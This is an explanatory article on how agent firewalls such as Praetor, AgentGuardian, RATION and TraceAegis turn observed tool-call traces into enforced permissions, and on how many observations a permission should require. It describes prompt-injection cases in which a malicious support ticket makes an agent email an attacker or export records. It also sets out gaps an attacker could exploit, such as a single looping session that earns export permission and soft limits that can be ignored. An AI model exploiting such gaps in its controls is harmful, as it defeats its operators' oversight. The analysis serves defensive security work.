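# How often an AI agent's behaviour should be observed before it becomes an enforced permission

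## What does it mean to turn observed behaviour into a rule?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools, for example to look up an account, open a file, send an email or issue a payment. It chooses each step based on the user's request and what it has read so far. An organisation that deploys an agent has to decide which actions to permit. One approach is to record what the agent does for a while, then turn the record into rules that allow familiar actions and block or question the rest. This approach needs a support threshold, which is the minimum number of times a behaviour must be observed before it enters the rules.

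A tool call is one request by the agent to a tool, containing the tool's name and its arguments, such as "send email" with an address and a message. A session is one run of the agent on one task, starting with the user's request. A trace is the recorded sequence of tool calls in a session. Dang (2026), in *Enforcing Benign Trajectories*, writes a trace as τ = ⟨(t₁, p₁), (t₂, p₂), …, (tₖ, pₖ)⟩, where each t is a tool name and each p is the set of arguments for that call. Dang's firewall, Praetor, sits between an agent and its tools and learns its rules from a collection of traces.

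Dang's example is a customer-service agent with tools for reading a support ticket, writing a summary and sending an email. Choosing a threshold becomes a problem if the agent can also issue refunds and export customer records. Suppose its operator watches it for 500 sessions. In nearly all of them, it reads a ticket, writes a summary and emails the customer. In five sessions (1%), it also issues a refund, which is a legitimate part of its job. In one session, it exports a customer's record, and nobody knows why. The customer may have asked for a copy of the data, or the model may have chosen the wrong tool. The ticket may also have contained a prompt injection, meaning instructions an attacker plants in data the agent reads. The operator must now draw up an allowlist, a list of what the agent may do, and decide whether to include refunds and exports.

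### Why operators do not simply write the rules by hand

Under the long-established security principle of least privilege, a program should have only the access its job requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes the principle as rarely achieved in practice and especially hard to achieve for general-purpose agents, which take varied tasks in ordinary language and choose their tools as they go. Organisations tend to grant too much access at the start. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the user who asked. In another scenario, an organisation grants broad access to an agent that sorts support tickets. An attacker who compromises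 a scheduling component then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

Excess permission is a particular danger in an agent because text can redirect it. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a trade-off in which an agent often needs elevated privileges to finish complex tasks alone, but those privileges increase the damage a prompt injection can do. The customer-service agent reads strangers' messages all day, and any message could contain an injection. The damage it can do depends on which tools the agent is allowed to call.

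A narrow policy is hard to write in advance. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that recommends trips, where a policy that listed the allowed inputs would have to name every destination and landmark. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) points out that an agent can also combine its tools in any order, and that no developer programmed these combinations, so the full set of things it can do is not known beforehand.

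Their answer assumes that an agent deployed for one purpose will mostly repeat itself, and that departures from its routine deserve suspicion. For instance, an email agent can forward a message and then delete it, but Sequeira and Iqbal note that this is unusual and may be the work of an attacker who wants to remove the traces. The assumption is less reliable for an open-ended assistant, and Dang restricts Praetor's intended use to agents with a narrow task and a small, stable set of tools.

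*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* describes another way, besides observation, to avoid writing rules by hand: a language model translates written policies and tool descriptions into formal rules. An operator still has reason to want a record of the agent's behaviour as well, because written policy covers what the agent ought to do rather than what it did.

### From record to rule

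Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a built-in command that uses past behaviour to suggest permissions, so that users don't have to keep approving the same commands. Classmethod's *I tried having Claude Code organize the commands I always manually approve* describes how it scans up to 50 recent sessions, counts the tool calls, and keeps the read-only ones as candidates for the allowlist. Limiting the candidates to read-only calls requires a judgement about harm, which can't be made from frequency alone.

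Fuller systems also begin by recording. Praetor's log holds one line per tool call, with the tool name, the arguments, a session identifier and the time. Without the session identifier, nobody could tell five refunds in five sessions from five refunds in one. The observation window is the period or set of sessions from which the system derives its rules. Dang assumes that the agent behaves legitimately throughout this window, as do Abaev and colleagues. If the unexplained export was an attack, that assumption is false and the record is contaminated, meaning that the data from which the system learns includes harmful behaviour.

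Next the operator chooses what to count as a behaviour, which can be a tool, a tool with a certain pattern of arguments, or a sequence of calls. The choice changes the totals. The refund tool has five observations, but if the agent issued three of the refunds before writing the summary and two after it, there are two sequences, with three and two observations. A threshold of four would then admit the tool but reject both sequences. Counting sequences does add protection. In Dang's illustration, an injected ticket tells the agent to skip the summary and email the attacker immediately. A rule about tools would allow this because the agent may send email, but a rule about sequences would block it because no recorded trace shows an email sent directly after reading a ticket.

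The next step is generalisation, which means allowing more than the record contains. The customer-service agent may have written to 500 different addresses in 500 sessions, and a rule that listed only those addresses would fail on the next customer. AgentGuardian, the system of Abaev and colleagues, groups similar inputs and derives a regular expression, a template that an input has to match, from each group. These templates can allow more than intended. Abaev and colleagues describe one rule for a research agent's file-reading tool as limiting the agent to text files in two folders. But the pattern they print ends with an alternative that matches any path without spaces, so it would also allow text files from other folders.

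The support threshold then removes any behaviour observed too few times. Its effect depends on whether it is applied before or after generalisation. If an agent has opened three files in a folder once each, a threshold of three applied to single files rejects them all. The same threshold applied to the folder accepts them, along with every other file in it.

The system enforces a rule when the agent makes a tool call, before the call takes effect. Praetor blocks a call that does not fit the rule, returns an error, and leaves the session unchanged so the agent can try something else. AgentGuardian raises an alert and tells the model to interrupt its work, and in critical cases it may end the run. A more cautious operator can start in alert-only mode, which reports violations without blocking them.

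Finally, somebody has to revise the rules, because agents change for legitimate reasons, which is called drift. In Praetor, a person reviews blocked calls and approves the good ones, and the next scheduled rebuild adds them to the rules. Once enforcement has begun, repetition alone is therefore no longer enough for a behaviour to become permitted.

### The four decisions

Ben Naim (2026), in *Runtime-Derived Least Privilege for AI Agents*, names four decisions in these steps: granularity, closure, confidence and validity. He is a vice-president at ARMO, a security vendor that sells a product for making these decisions, and his article offers no measurements. Its vocabulary is still useful because it separates choices that are often left implicit in software. The behaviours seen in an observation window range from constant to rare, but a rule has to return a definite answer for each.

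Granularity is the layer at which the rules operate, which can be network connections, the requests a program makes to the operating system, or the tool calls themselves. Ben Naim favours tool calls for most agents, with the other layers in support, because the lower layers don't show what an agent is asking for inside a permitted connection. In the running example, a ticket lookup and a record export may go to the same server. A count of network connections would group the single export with hundreds of lookups, so the export would pass any threshold the operator set.

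Closure is the step from what the agent did to what it may do, and it comes in three kinds.

- Under literal closure the two are identical. If a research agent fetched a file from a cloud storage folder named "research-corpus-v2", the rule permits that operation on that folder only, and it fails as soon as someone renames the folder.
- Under structural closure the rule keeps the form of the action and lets the particulars vary. The same agent may fetch files from any folder whose name begins with the research-corpus prefix, but it still may not write to them.
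- Under probabilistic closure the rule also takes account of how usual the action is, and sends anything beyond a set number of standard deviations to a reviewer. Suppose the agent fetches 20 files in an average session, with a standard deviation of 5. With the limit at three standard deviations, a session with more than 35 fetches would go to review, even if every single fetch was of a permitted kind.

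Ben Naim recommends structural closure as the usual choice, provided the operator writes down which details may vary. Most tools produce literal closure unless someone intervenes, and he says it stops working within days.

Confidence covers how often a behaviour must be observed before it becomes a rule (the support threshold) and how to treat behaviours that fall below that threshold. Validity covers when a rule expires. A new model version, a rewritten prompt, an added tool or a change in access rights can each make earlier observations a poor guide to how the agent behaves now.

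### False blocks and missed attacks

A rule can block a legitimate action, which is a false block, or allow a harmful one, which is a missed attack. The example of the customer-service agent shows how changing the threshold makes one error less likely and the other more likely.

| Sessions required | Refund (5 sessions) | Export (1 session) | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed | Allowed | A malicious ticket can have the agent export customer records |
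| 3 | Allowed | Blocked | If the export was a proper data request, the next such customer gets no answer |
| 10 | Blocked | Blocked | About one legitimate task in a hundred fails for want of a refund |

With a threshold of one, anything that happened during the window becomes a permission, including whatever an attacker managed to cause. With a threshold of ten, the rules block a routine part of the job because it is uncommon. *AI Workload Baseline and Drift Detection* (Hirschberg, 2026) describes the same dilemma for alerts, where a tight baseline triggers an alert at every change and a loose one lets real threats blend into the noise. A threshold of three leaves some margin in the table only because this window happened to contain five refunds, and another 500 sessions might contain fewer.

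The threshold cannot stop attacks that use only permitted behaviour. If an attacker uses a fraudulent ticket to trick the agent into issuing a refund, the agent needs only the refund tool, so any threshold that keeps refunds available also allows the attack. Dang calls this a within-profile exploit. Protecting against it requires limits on the tool's arguments, such as the amount or the recipient, or a person to approve the payment.

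Two rates measure these errors. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. The benign task failure rate is the share of legitimate tasks that fail because the rules blocked a call they needed. A blocked call doesn't always make a task fail, because the agent can sometimes recover. In Dang's test on 100 legitimate traces, Praetor blocked 12 calls but only two tasks failed. The way failures are classified can also make a system look better than it is. Abaev and colleagues ran 80 legitimate tasks and put six failures in a separate category, because the model had invented a file name or proposed an irrelevant tool and the rules had flagged it. It was sensible to stop those calls, but a user would still have seen six failures.

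### What the threshold counts

A threshold on counts uses the total number of times a behaviour occurred. This is easy to compute, but retries can inflate it. If the export tool had returned an error, the agent might have retried it eight times in one session, giving the export eight observations to the refund's five. A threshold on distinct sessions would still count the export once. Ben Naim recommends using both, with more than N occurrences across more than M distinct sessions, and suggests N = 5 and M = 3 as a starting point for a stable agent over fourteen days. Distinct sessions are better evidence than repeats, but they can also share a cause, as when one customer opens the same ticket on four consecutive days.

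Some rules limit a quantity to a range, such as the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), the hour of the day or the size of a payment. Hirschberg shows why an operator would want a range. An agent that normally reads 50 records an hour and suddenly reads 5,000 is using the same permission, so checking a list of permitted actions would not reveal the change. Praetor takes the smallest and largest observed values and widens each end by 5%. If the five refunds ranged from $12 to $80, it would accept amounts from $11.40 to $84.

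AgentGuardian also sets its limits from observed extremes. Its published rule for the file-reading tool allows at most 9,318 input tokens and permits use only between 07:33 and 20:25. In their evaluation, Abaev and colleagues allowed up to twice the learned value for everything except the time of day, but half of the false blocks still came from legitimate tasks with unusually long inputs or processing times. A maximum depends on one observation, however many sessions the operator has watched. If the session with the unexplained export were also the longest of the 500, it would set the token limit for all the others unless the operator had removed it first.

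## How many observations do existing systems require?

The published rules require between one and six observations before they allow a behaviour. These numbers are hard to compare because each system counts something different, such as a tool, a pair of consecutive tools, or a tool together with the calls before it. We can compare the rules by applying them all to the customer-service agent's 500 sessions. Suppose the agent read the ticket, wrote the summary and sent the email in 494 sessions. In three others it also issued a refund before writing the summary, and in two it issued the refund between the summary and the email. In the remaining session it read the ticket, exported the customer's record and stopped.

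### Praetor's threshold of three

Praetor counts states, each consisting of a tool and the names of up to three tools that the agent called just before it, in order. Sending an email straight after reading a ticket is therefore a different state from sending one after reading a ticket and writing a summary. Dang calls the number of preceding tools the context width, w, and sets it to 3 by default. Each time the agent moves from one state to the next, Praetor records a transition and stores the arguments of the new call with it.

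Praetor then derives limits on the arguments of each transition, including the ranges with 5% margins for numbers. For free text, it converts each observed string into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It averages these embeddings and accepts a new string if its embedding is no further from the average than the furthest observed one, plus a margin of 0.05. It accepts only observed values for arguments that have a fixed set of options or whose names match a list of sensitive patterns, such as file paths.

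The support threshold, θ, is also 3 by default. Praetor adds up the transitions that leave each state. If the total is below θ, it removes the state and every transition into or out of it. This can push neighbouring states below the threshold, so Praetor repeats the step until nothing changes. It then discards any state that the agent can no longer reach from the start of a session. Dang's stated reason for the threshold is that rarely visited states produce unreliable estimates of the argument limits.

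This rule fails on the customer-service agent if applied exactly as printed. The email is the last call in almost every session, so no transition leaves the email state, its total is zero, and Praetor removes it. The summary state then loses nearly all of its outgoing transitions, so Praetor removes it too, followed by the ticket state. Only the starting point remains, and Praetor would block every call. The same happens to any workflow without loops, however many sessions the operator records.

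Dang also describes terminal states, from which no further call is allowed, and reports a customer-service model with 450 states. The program behind those results therefore probably treats the ends of sessions differently. The simplest repair is to count the end of a session as a transition, so that each state's total equals its number of visits. The 500 sessions then give these totals:

| State | Visits | Kept when θ = 3? |
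|---|---|---|
| Read ticket, at the start | 500 | Yes |
| Write summary, after ticket | 496 | Yes |
| Send email, after ticket and summary | 494 | Yes |
| Issue refund, after ticket | 3 | Yes |
| Write summary, after ticket and refund | 3 | Yes |
| Send email, after ticket, refund and summary | 3 | Yes |
| Issue refund, after ticket and summary | 2 | No |
| Send email, after ticket, summary and refund | 2 | No |
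| Export record, after ticket | 1 | No |

The agent may now issue a refund before it writes the summary but not afterwards. The order of these steps probably makes no difference to the customer, but each order is a separate state, and only one of them reached three visits.

Praetor can still remove a state with three visits, because it repeats the removal step. Suppose the agent had skipped the summary in one of the three early-refund sessions and gone straight to the email. The refund state would still have three visits, but two would lead to a summary and one to an email. Both later states would fall below the threshold, so Praetor would remove them. The refund state would then have no transitions left, and Praetor would remove it in the next round.

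A wider context also makes the threshold harder to reach, because it divides the same calls among more states and each state gets fewer visits. When Dang widened the context from three tools to four and then five, legitimate transitions fell below the threshold and the benign task failure rate rose from 2.0% to 3.2% and then 7.1%. Dang kept the threshold, θ, at 3 in those tests. Dang states that a higher θ reduces successful attacks and increases false blocks, but reports no results for any other value, so there is no evidence that 3 works better than 2 or 10.

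### When one session is enough

Praetor counts transitions across all sessions together, so a loop within one session can give a state enough transitions to meet the threshold. For example, if an agent reads a ticket and then calls a failing export tool eight times in a row, that session alone gives the state "export, after three exports" four outgoing transitions, which is more than the threshold.

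This simple loop would still not make exports permissible. The agent has to pass through its first three export calls to reach the repeated state, and each call has a different history and therefore its own state. Praetor removes those three states because each has only one visit, which makes the repeated state unreachable.

The rule can let through a loop that returns to familiar calls. Suppose the operator has recorded three sessions of an agent that often reads several tickets in a row. In each of the first two, it reads six tickets. In the third, it reads three tickets and exports a record, and goes through that cycle four times. The next table applies the rule as printed, with no allowance for the ends of sessions.

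| State | Transitions out, sessions 1 and 2 | Transitions out, session 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ticket of the session | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Second ticket of the session | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Third ticket of the session | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Ticket, after three tickets | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Export, after three tickets | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| First ticket after an export | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Second ticket after an export | 0 | 3 | 3 |
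| Third ticket after an export | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Every state meets the threshold, so Praetor removes nothing and the agent may export records from now on. All four exports happened in the third session. The other two sessions contributed only ordinary ticket reading, which supported the route to the first export. If a malicious ticket caused the third session, the attacker needed to succeed only once.

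The example also shows that the rule does not fully match Dang's reason for it. Praetor estimates argument limits separately for each transition, but it applies the threshold to states. The agent moved directly from the third ticket of a session to an export only once, but Praetor keeps that transition because the states at both ends have enough transitions in total. Its argument limits therefore rest on a single observation. If the agent asked the export tool for 100 records, Praetor would accept any number from 95 to 105. A minimum for each transition would fit the stated reason better. For arguments with fixed options, one observation is enough to allow a value, whatever θ is.

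### Counting sessions as well as occurrences

Ben Naim's starting point is more than five occurrences across more than three sessions. This threshold would stop the export in that example, because the exports occurred four times in a single session.

The 500 sessions included five refunds, each in a different session, so refunds would meet a minimum of five but fail a rule that requires more than five. An operator who applied the starting point as written would leave out a legitimate action that occurs in 1% of sessions.

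The session condition matters only when a behaviour repeats within a session. If the agent never issues more than one refund per session, six refunds take six sessions, so the four-session minimum has no effect. The condition excludes a call that the agent retried 100 times across three sessions. A behaviour could just meet both minimums with three occurrences in one session and one in each of three others.

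Ben Naim says the right values depend on the length of the window and how heavily the agent is used, but he gives no method for adjusting his numbers and does not evaluate them. The adjustment could be large. An agent with 10 sessions a day runs 140 in his 14-day window, so a behaviour that occurs at most once per session must appear in 4.3% of them to be observed six times. For an agent with 1,000 sessions a day, 0.04% is enough. The same rule would therefore exclude many of the first agent's legitimate actions but very little of what the second agent does.

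He uses the agent's own session history to determine what counts as a distinct session. If an operator's software opens a new session every time an agent restarts after an error, for example, a single task with three restarts could produce four sessions.

### Systems that accept a single observation

AgentGuardian learns a graph of permitted tool sequences. Abaev and colleagues link one tool to another if the second directly followed the first in at least one recorded sequence, so the single export in the 500 sessions would become a permitted step after reading a ticket. The graph also marks which tools the agent may call repeatedly. In their example, a research agent may repeat its file-reading and web-search tools, and the graph sets no maximum.

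AgentGuardian similarly sets no minimum group size at any step in building its input templates, so an unusual input that occurred once can end up with its own rule. The system turns each recorded call into a list of 150 numbers that represents the input, the model's reasoning, the result, and details such as token counts and times, and it uses these lists to group similar calls. Every call belongs to exactly one group, and every group produces a rule. AgentGuardian drafts the templates from shared beginnings and endings among the inputs. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then merges the drafts into a smaller set that should still cover all the legitimate inputs.

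Abaev and colleagues mention that an operator could exclude rare inputs with a minimum-frequency threshold or a manual review, but they don't say what the threshold should be. In their experiments, they learned the rules for each application from 60 sample tasks, so even a minimum of three tasks would have excluded anything that occurred in fewer than 5% of them. The number of samples also affected how broad the rules were. A template learned from 10 samples accepted any text, while one learned from 60 was much narrower.

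A single observation is also enough to pass the first of two checks in *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), a system that flags abnormal traces for investigation. One of its test agents directs patients to hospital departments by looking up their symptoms, finding the right departments and fetching a checklist from each. TraceAegis arranges the tools in levels according to the order in which the agent calls them, then splits every trace into paths that run down through the levels. A trace that visits orthopaedics and then psychiatry becomes two paths, one for each department. This makes good use of limited data, because a rare combination of departments can consist of two common paths.

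A new trace passes TraceAegis's structural check if each of its paths has appeared at least once before, and that one appearance counts permanently. Liu and colleagues state as a formal property of their method that new data can add relationships between tools but can never invalidate old ones. A single odd trace can also affect how TraceAegis interprets the others, because it first places each tool according to its earliest position in any trace, and later steps of the method can only move the tool closer to the start.

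The second check does have a kind of frequency cut-off. It covers the conditions under which the agent takes a path, such as the symptoms that lead to orthopaedics. A language model writes these conditions from the recorded examples and is prompted to keep those "appearing in most instances" and remove outliers. The prompt gives no percentage, and the instruction is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' explanatory example, in which one patient with knee pain and one with arm pain are both sent to orthopaedics. The resulting rule accepts both symptoms, although each appeared in only half the instances. If the model followed the instruction literally for a busy department, it might find no symptom common enough to keep. How often a condition has to occur therefore depends on how the model interprets the prompt.

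*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) also allows a tool after a single observation, but only for similar tasks. It sorts past user requests into categories, such as order management or account management. For each category, it lists every tool the agent used in past runs without an attack. When a new request arrives, a language model assigns it to a category, and RATION blocks any tool not on that category's list. In the customer-service example, one export during a data request would allow exports for other data requests but not for refund requests, if the categories separated the two.

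When a request fits none of the categories, RATION allows all the available tools and applies the highest limits found in any category. The operator has the least evidence about how such a task normally runs, so this choice favours completing unfamiliar tasks over containing attacks.

RATION also has rules that need no past observations because they come from the user's request. If the user asks the agent to email a report to a particular address, the system blocks emails to any other address. In tests that added the controls one at a time, these rules accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks.

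### Limits based on percentiles

RATION treats quantities differently from tools. It limits the total tool calls in a run, the calls that change data or contact somebody outside, and the tokens used. Each limit is the 95th percentile of past benign runs in the same category. Du and colleagues use the nearest-rank method, which sorts the n past values from smallest to largest and takes the one at position 0.95 × n, rounded up.

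With 100 past runs, the limit is the 95th-smallest value, and at most five runs exceed it. With 20 runs, it is the 19th-smallest value, and at most one run exceeds it. With fewer than 20 runs, the position always rounds up to the number of runs, so the limit is the largest value observed, and one unusual run can set it.

With enough runs, about 5% of the benign runs used to set a limit exceed it by construction, or fewer if several runs have the same value. Since there are three limits, the share that exceeds at least one could be from 5% to 15%. It would be near 5% if the same long runs exceeded all three, which is plausible because more calls usually mean more tokens.

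When the sample is small, new runs exceed the limits more often than the old runs did. Suppose a category has 20 past runs, the limit is the 19th-lowest value, and a new run comes from the same distribution with no ties. The new value is equally likely to fall in any of the 21 positions below, between and above the old values. Two of those positions are above the limit, so the chance of exceeding it is 2/21, or 9.5%. With five past runs, the limit is the maximum, and the chance is 1/6, or about 17%.

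Small samples probably affected Du and colleagues' experiments. On AgentDyn, a set of open-ended test tasks, the undefended agent completed 68.3% of tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 11.7 percentage points. An interval that wide implies about 60 tasks. They divided these among 13 named categories and held out a fifth of the tasks each time for testing, which leaves fewer than four tasks per category on average. Unless the agent ran each task several times, most of the 95th percentiles were just the largest values observed.

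Du and colleagues also compared the 95th percentile with two alternatives, the 80th percentile and the maximum.

| Measure | 80th percentile | 95th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, telecom tasks | 6.8% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Attack success rate, AgentDyn | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Legitimate tasks completed, telecom tasks | 73.6% | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| Legitimate tasks completed, AgentDyn | 66.7% | 63.3% | 61.7% |

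The agent completed more legitimate tasks under the strictest limits than under any of the looser ones, which is the opposite of what one would expect. The confidence interval on AgentDyn is wide, so the differences there are probably noise. The comparison gives no reason to prefer the 95th percentile to the alternatives.

The choice may matter little because the limits are soft. When a call would exceed one, RATION holds the call, prompts the agent to reconsider, and then multiplies the limit by 1.5. A limit of 10 calls becomes 15 after the first interruption and 22.5 after the second. This lets an agent continue if it has a good reason, but an agent under an attacker's control could also continue by ignoring the warnings. By contrast, RATION blocks any tool that never appeared in the category's past runs, and the agent can't override the block by retrying.

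### Ignoring transitions seen only once

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold of two observations, with one exception. Its method is designed to predict an agent's next step and to spot runs that are likely to fail, so it learns from failed runs as well as successful ones. The method does not produce permissions, but someone could write an allowlist from its map of observed behaviour, and its filter is simple enough to compare with the others.

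The method first arranges the traces in a tree, where traces with the same opening steps share a branch. It then merges all points that the agent reached by the same activity, regardless of what came before. The customer-service agent would have one state for reading a ticket, one for issuing a refund and so on. Finally, the method drops any transition that occurred only once across all traces, unless that transition is the only way out of its state. Cho and colleagues explain that this removes one-off digressions without removing any states.

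In the 500 sessions, the agent went from reading a ticket to exporting a record only once, so the filter drops that step. It keeps both steps that lead to a refund, because the agent went from the ticket to a refund three times and from the summary to a refund twice.

Merging also creates routes that the agent never took. The refund state has one transition to the summary, from the early refunds, and another to the email, from the late ones. An agent could therefore read a ticket, issue a refund and send the email without writing a summary. It could also alternate between summaries and refunds indefinitely, because the map contains a transition in each direction. Praetor, which uses a longer context, would block both routes, but it also blocked the late refunds. Using less of the history gives each transition more observations, which helps legitimate but rare actions reach the threshold,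 but it also makes the rules accept combinations nobody has seen.

On the datasets that Cho and colleagues tested, the merged maps still rejected every randomly generated sequence and at least 99.9% of real sequences whose steps had been shuffled. But attackers don't have to choose steps at random, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the maps would resist an attack.

Two details would need attention if someone used this filter for permissions. It counts occurrences without regard to sessions, so a transition that happens twice in one session passes. The exception also keeps a transition observed only once if it is the only way out of a state, which is risky for an allowlist. For example, if the agent exported records in two sessions and then emailed the file in only one of them, the filter would keep the step from export to email.

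The filter also affects how much data the method needs. Cho and colleagues calculate that about 693 traces would give a 95% chance of observing all 51 transitions of a coding agent at least once, if each transition appears in at least 1% of traces. A cautious version of the filter would require each transition to appear in two separate traces, which raises the figure to about 930.

### Where a person's approval replaces the count

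Claude Code's permission command combines two kinds of evidence, repetition, which shows that the agent keeps doing something, and approval, which shows that a person accepted it. The command suggests frequent read-only calls for the user to allow. It looks back over at most 50 sessions, but this limit is not a minimum number of observations.

Dang does not say whether the threshold of three also applies to blocked calls that a person has approved for Praetor's next rebuild. If it does, a person may have to approve the same new sequence three times before Praetor stops blocking it. Otherwise, one approval is enough, and the argument limits for the new transition will be based on one example.

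### The same sessions under each rule

The table below shows the result of applying each rule to the 500 sessions, assuming that the end of a session counts as a transition for Praetor and that all the sessions belong to one task category for RATION.

| Rule | Early refund (3 sessions) | Late refund (2 sessions) | Export (1 session) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praetor | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Ben Naim's starting point, applied to tools | Sent for review | Sent for review | Sent for review |
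| AgentGuardian, with no frequency filter | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| RATION's tool list | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| TraceAegis, structural check only | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Cho and colleagues' filter | Kept | Kept | Dropped |

Only Cho and colleagues' filter, which they did not design for security, sorts all three behaviours correctly if the export was a mistake or an attack. If the export was a proper response to a customer's request, the three systems that accept a single observation sort all three correctly. The three rules that require more than one observation each give a different set of answers, and one more or one fewer session could have changed the result for each.

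## What can a given number of repetitions prove?

The number of times an agent repeats a behaviour is reasonable evidence of whether that behaviour is a regular part of its work. The count doesn't help show whether the behaviour is safe to allow unless somebody has checked what each occurrence did. Even then, a handful of harmless occurrences rules out only very high rates of harm.

### Is the behaviour a regular part of the work?

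Suppose a behaviour occurs in a fixed share p of sessions, and what happens in one session does not affect the others. Out of n sessions, the number X that contain the behaviour then follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = x) = C(n, x) · pˣ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ

Here C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x sessions from n. The chance that a behaviour misses a threshold of three sessions is the sum of these probabilities for x = 0, 1 and 2. If a refund occurs in 1% of sessions and the window is 500 sessions, the terms are 0.66%, 3.32% and 8.36%, which add up to about 12%. The table shows the same calculation for other rates and for a rule that requires more than five sessions.

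| True rate | Average number in 500 sessions | Chance of fewer than 3 | Chance of 5 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| 1% | 5 | 12% | 62% |
| 0.5% | 2.5 | 54% | 96% |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 98.6% | Over 99.9% |

At a true rate of 1%, a rule that requires more than five sessions would leave refunds out more often than not. To pass in 95% of windows this size, a behaviour needs a true rate of about 1.3% under the first rule and 2.1% under the second.

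A behaviour is even less likely to reach the threshold when the operator counts sequences instead of tools. Suppose the agent issues a refund before the summary in 0.6% of sessions and after it in 0.4%. If the operator counts the two orders separately, refunds before the summary miss a threshold of three in 42% of windows and refunds after it in 68%, compared with 12% for all refunds together.

In practice the operator knows the count and has to estimate the rate. Five refunds in 500 sessions give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 2.3% for the refund rate. The single export gives an interval of about 0.005% to 1.1% for the export rate. These intervals overlap, so the agent might export records as often as it issues refunds. If it does, a threshold of three would have separated the two actions only by chance.

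A threshold is also supposed to keep out the agent's occasional mistakes. A mistake that occurs in 0.1% of sessions has only a 1.4% chance of occurring in at least three of 500 sessions. But an agent with many tools can make many different mistakes, and if 200 of them each occur at that rate, about three will reach the threshold and become permissions. Requiring more than five sessions would exclude nearly all of these mistakes, but it would usually exclude refunds as well.

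This calculation does not account for harm. If a fault makes the agent refund the wrong customer in 1% of sessions, the faulty refund has the same 88% chance of appearing in at least three sessions as a correct refund that occurs equally often.

### How many harmless cases does it take to rule out harm?

For safety, the operator needs cases that somebody has checked. Suppose each refund has the same probability ε of being harmful, independently of the others. The probability that n refunds in a row are all harmless is (1 − ε)ⁿ. If that probability is below 5%, a harmless record would be surprising, so at 95% confidence the operator can exclude that value of ε. The highest rate that remains possible is:

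ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The approximation is called the rule of three, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand described it for doctors in 1983. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits one of their examples. A new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan, had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The upper limit on its risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, but the known risk of the old agent was 0.15%, so this record could not show that the new agent was as safe as the old one.

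*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the approximation only for more than 30 cases. With five cases, it gives 60% while the exact formula gives 45%, so the next table uses the exact formula. The last column contains a different kind of estimate, explained below.

| Harmless cases in a row | Highest harm rate not excluded, at 95% confidence | Average harm rate, starting from a uniform prior |
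|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 20% |
| 5 | 45% | 14% |
| 10 | 26% | 8.3% |
| 59 | 5% | 1.6% |
| 299 | 1% | 0.33% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.03% |

The strictest published threshold requires six repetitions. Even if a reviewer had checked six refunds and found them all harmless, the true harm rate could still be 39%.

Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, make this calculation for a product that their company, Pheo, sells. The product holds an agent's actions for human approval and, after ten clean approvals in a row, lets the agent take that kind of action unattended. They note that ten clean approvals cannot rule out a failure rate of 25.9%. They propose setting a tolerable failure rate for each kind of action and calculating the required number of approvals from it. Writing documentation would need 29 clean approvals at a tolerance of 10%, running ordinary shell commands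 59 at 5%, and changing business logic 149 at 2%. For the 13 most severe kinds of action, such as reading credentials or deleting a repository, no number of approvals would be enough. The product already enforces that last rule but still uses ten approvals for everything else.

After ten harmless cases, the upper limit on the harm rate is 26%, but this is not an estimate that about a quarter of future cases will be harmful. A Bayesian calculation gives an estimate by starting from a prior, a distribution that describes what the operator believed about the rate before seeing the cases. With a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the updated distribution after k harmless cases is Beta(1, k + 1). Its mean, 1/(k + 2), is also the probability that the next case is harmful. This probability is 1/7 after five harmless cases and 1/12 after ten.

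The answer depends heavily on the prior. For the 167 patients, Winkler and colleagues tried a prior based on the old agent's record, which gave an average risk of 0.022% and a 95% limit of 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the limit from the rule of three. They argue that a uniform prior is rarely a sensible description of people's beliefs, since it gives even odds that the true rate is above 50%.

The same applies to refunds. Suppose the operator already expects one refund in a thousand to be harmful, and believes this about as firmly as if they had seen 100 past refunds. In the terms used above, that is a Beta(0.1, 99.9) prior. Five harmless refunds lower the expected harm rate only from 0.1% to 0.095%, so nearly all of the operator's confidence still comes from what they believed about refunds beforehand.

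Another way to measure the evidence is to compare how likely the record is under two harm rates. Five harmless refunds are about 30 times as likely if 1% of refunds are harmful as if half are, but only 1.03 times as likely if 0.5% are harmful as if 1% are. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates for safety tests of language models that raising this second ratio to ten takes 458 harmless cases. A short run of repetitions can therefore expose an action that usually causes harm, but it can't distinguish an action that rarely causes harm from one that does so twice as often.

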